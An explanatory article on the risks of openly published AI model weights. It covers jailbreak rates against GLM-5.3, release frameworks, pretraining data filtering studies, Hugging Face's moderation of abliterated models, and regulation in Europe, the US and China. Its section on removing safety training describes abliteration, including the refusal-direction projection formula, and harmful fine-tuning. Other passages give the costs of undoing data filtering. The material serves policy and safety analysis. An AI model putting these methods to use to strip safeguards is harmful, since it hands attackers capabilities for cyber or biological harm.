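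The delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start, but it didn't make the published model hard to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also screens requests on its own servers, which Z.ai can't do for a downloaded model, so the gap reflects how each company releases its models as well as the quality of Z.ai's safety training.

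In November, Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published advice for such decisions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Stage the release or admit only vetted users |
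| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend the release |

A developer has to judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from its weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before release and measure what it can then do. By this standard, a model that is safe enough to offer through an interface may be too dangerous to publish.

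The framework is voluntary and sets no test score at which an open-weight model becomes too dangerous. Developers make an overall judgement that includes how well society can defend itself, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

A developer that publishes a model can forbid certain uses in the licence. This gives it a legal claim that it can use against a company selling a product under its own name. An anonymous uploader is much harder to sue, and a licence would do little to stop CopyCop's operators in Moscow. Uploaders and programmers also often drop the restrictions when they pass a model on. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which forbids no uses, so it has no legal claim over how the model is used.

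### How people remove safety training

After a model is openly published, the only safeguards that everyone receives are those in its weights. Developers usually rely on safety training, but people can remove its effects in several ways.

One common method, abliteration, needs no further training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, traces it to a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. To find this part, a program runs the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and averages the vectors that a layer computes for each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction linked to refusal. If r is this direction, scaled to length one, the program replaces each vector h with

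$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

In a two-dimensional example, h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0) give h′ = (0, 4). This removes the part of h that lies along r and leaves the rest unchanged. The program can build this change into the weights, so the result is an ordinary checkpoint.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid the safety training, and others in which the attackers had the model itself write those examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may accidentally make it less safe.

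### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals exposes only knowledge the model already contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data for some of them. As a safety precaution, they tested the models on fairly harmless knowledge from the same fields, such as how scientists modify viruses.

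The researchers used another language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A program then searched the pretraining data and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. The strictest filter removed the rest. A less strict version sent the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

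Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second test, they had the model score each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test and showed no loss of general ability.

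O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps. They also still lacked the removed knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly broke the safeguard used for comparison.

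Ten thousand steps is a large improvement but not a large expense. By the rule of six operations per weight and token, the attack takes

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 3.05 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H100, that is about nine hours and $26. Pretraining the model took 1,800 times as much computation. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing won't stop an attacker and expect suitable training text to be the main obstacle. The makers of the biology test and its companion datasets reported spending more than $200,000 on them, and text about real weapons would take rarer expertise to write.

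That obstacle disappears when the missing data is easy to get. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn to fill gaps in proteins, much as BERT fills gaps in sentences. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences, which are in a public database, restored the lost ability for at most about $80.

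Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents to lower the probability of the actual next token. This taught the model to predict medical text badly but had little effect on its general predictions. In their largest model, it raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering about twentyfold.

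| Experiment | Weights | Fine-tuning needed to restore the ability | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens | $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion | 12 to 20 hours on an H100 | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, filtering only | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, with the added steps | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | 3 cents |

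The $50 is Maiwald and colleagues' own estimate and assumes a higher rental price than the $26 above. The costs for medicine use the earlier H100 price and cover only computing time. The experiments also set different standards. Glarou and Jaggi counted the ability as restored once the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, which is probably easier than learning particular facts. After a longer attack, their model with the added steps was still worse at medical questions than the one with filtering alone. The effect grew with model size, but nobody has shown that it continues in models hundreds of times larger.

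Better filters also won't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Someone can therefore make up for the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine, although they may then not need the model. A safeguard added after pretraining helped against this attack, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

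Filtering training data doesn't suit every kind of harm either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents but fails for general tendencies such as abusive language. Writing fake news is surely a general tendency, because a model that can write a true report can write a false one in the same style. Cyberattacks are also hard to prevent by filtering, since GLM-5.3 became better at exploiting flaws when Z.ai trained it to find them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

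There is also a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same filters can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. Someone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Outsiders can at least inspect a biology filter's list of terms if the developer publishes it.

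### What the Hub removes and leaves up

Hugging Face can make a dangerous model harder to find. According to Stokel-Walker, its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In July 2026 the Hub still held more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", which is also the name of a program that removes safety training. Most of these models may not break the policy, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't prove that someone designed it for attacks.

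In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November.

| Model | How the uploader describes it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audnai's GLM-5.3 for attacks | "Abliterated for offensive cyber" | Removed |
| Audnai's other GLM-5.3 | Abliterated; refuses 7.5% of harmful requests | Available to users who accept conditions |
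| Audnai's Kimi K3.1 | Unrestricted | Available |
| dealignai's GLM-5.3 | "Built for offensive cybersecurity"; produced working ransomware in tests | Available |

The names of Audnai's two GLM-5.3 models differ only in the words "for offensive cyber". If the weights are the same, an uploader can get around the policy by choosing a blander name. But dealignai openly advertises a purpose that the policy seems to forbid, so a rule about names can't explain why Hugging Face removed one model and left others. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked for the reason.

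Audnai's second model is a gated download. On a gated page, the uploader can require visitors to log in and accept terms, or can approve each request. This suits a developer that wants to know who has its model, as the Grover team did when it vetted researchers. Here, however, the person who published the version without safeguards controls access, and anyone who gets access can pass the files on.

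The critics accept that removal won't stop a determined criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a person could strip out the safeguards without help, but that offering finished models to everyone is a different matter. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics, believes their possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

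Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the Heretic program, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it merely turns a model into an answering machine. Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, which is hard to check because download counts don't show what people do with a model. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. Hugging Face needed a model that would process attack code during a break-in to its own systems, but GLM-5.2 did this without having to be abliterated.

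Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, feels torn and reportedly wants researchers to look for a middle way, in which people can customise a model without removing all its safeguards. On the evidence so far, removing models that uploaders advertise for attacks would do little harm to legitimate users, who could still adapt the original. It would mainly hinder people who can run a finished model but can't alter one themselves.

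### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A new owner may soon make these decisions. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date, so the companies are still separate.

Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the Hub will stay open to models from every developer, support several cloud providers and work with other makers' processors. He also promises that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. He says more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and that Nvidia already contributes more open models and datasets than anyone else.

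The promises would still let Nvidia favour itself by supporting rival processors but making new models run well on its own first. It would also employ the developers of the Transformers library and of llama.cpp, which many people use on computers without an Nvidia chip. The open licences of both programs offer some protection, since dissatisfied programmers could copy the code and continue without Nvidia. They would find it much harder to rebuild a website with 3 million models and persuade its users to move.

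Antitrust officials at the US Justice Department are asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If they find a problem, they could seek binding conditions, which would be stronger than promises in a blog post.

Huang offers help with safety but doesn't say how Nvidia would treat uncensored models. Nvidia earns money when people run models on its processors, which gives it a reason to keep the Hub's selection large. But it has more to lose than Hugging Face if governments blame the Hub for an attack.

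### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they publish the weights and information about the model's design under a free and open-source licence, but they must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

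The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As Tse and colleagues explain, the developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whatever the licence. Under the original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

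The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which puts it below the threshold, although it was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. Developers of open-weight models will find it hard to report incidents, since they don't see what people do with the copies.

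People who modify a model can take on duties of their own. Tse and colleagues say this happens when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest the simpler test of whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

Hardly any uploader would reach that threshold. For the earlier example with 7 billion weights, a third of the pretraining compute is 2.8 × 10²² operations, about 67,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run used. Abliteration takes even less compute than fine-tuning. Someone can therefore remove all of a model's refusals and stay far below the threshold, even though this may change the risk more than compute-intensive training in a new language would. The threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could decide otherwise in a particular case, but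 it would first have to find out who the uploader was.

### American and Chinese policy

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish open-weight models. A year later the industry feared a ban on Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI leaders spoke out against a ban, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested he opposed it but didn't quite say so.

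On 24 July Huang shared *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose first 25 signers included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Willison counted 235 signers by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Kurtz's company, CrowdStrike, was one of the original signers, so a person can object to abliterated models and still support open weights.

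The signers concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. Many signers would profit if the government agreed, including Nvidia, which sells the processors that open models run on, and Microsoft, which rents out computing power.

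A ban on Chinese models would leave American users with less capable open-weight models. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December 2026, while Ergo, the best American one, was almost three months further behind the closed models than Kimi. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and let other countries lead in open models.

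A ban could keep Chinese models out of American companies' products and off American websites, but it would do little about foreign websites or existing copies. A column on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and recommends that governments strengthen their cyber defences instead. Delaying access is still useful because defenders can use the time to fix flaws, but the column's advice holds for models that people can already download.

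Versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 were still on the Hub in November. The US government has so far acted partly as a tester of such models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. At that point, CAISI can warn people about a model's abilities and weak safeguards, but it can't prevent the release.

China officially supports openness while calling for more responsibility. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative encourages developers to share AI technology under open-source terms. Its binding rules on generative AI, also from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't directly cover a foreigner who downloads Chinese weights.

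In September 2026 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities, and state which uses they prohibit. These are only recommendations. A stated prohibition, like a licence, is also hard to enforce once the model is on someone else's machine.

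China could limit open-weight models more effectively than the United States or the European Union, because the leading developers are Chinese. A Chinese requirement to test models before publication would apply to Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek while they still had sole control of the weights. It would also slow the companies that have given China its lead in open models.

### Hosted models and the concentration of power

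A company that hosts its own model can withdraw access at any time. The news site Newsroom America (2026) reports that Anthropic automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons and can close accounts. However, Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards if the company lets them fine-tune it, and a banned customer may return under another name.

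Hosting companies have some of the same control over open-weight models. A company that runs Kimi K3 for its customers could refuse dangerous requests or check customers' identities. This becomes less effective as models shrink, because more people can run them on rented machines. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each. They fit on three H100s, which rent for about $9 an hour in total. The company that rents out those machines may know its customer's name, but it doesn't normally see what the model writes.

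The main objection to relying on hosted models is that a company that can withdraw access from criminals can also raise its prices, retire a model that researchers depend on or exclude a whole country. The signers of the July letter add that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which outsiders couldn't examine properly. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing such a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

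Open weights spread this power less widely than the argument suggests. Most new derivatives are built on Alibaba's Qwen models, Nvidia may soon own the main distribution site, and only large organisations can run the biggest models unaided. Still, a hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Alibaba or Nvidia decides. So can a criminal, and a developer can't give the hospital this independence without also giving it to the criminal.

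Developers may instead be able to restrict only some of a model's abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that developers of closed models offer the public a version trained on filtered data and reserve the full version for trusted users. A developer could also publish the filtered weights and host the complete model. Researchers, hospitals and small companies would then have their own copies of a model that meets most of their needs, and the developer could still withdraw access to the dangerous abilities. The developer would also decide who gets that access, though supporters of open weights want this kind of power spread more widely.
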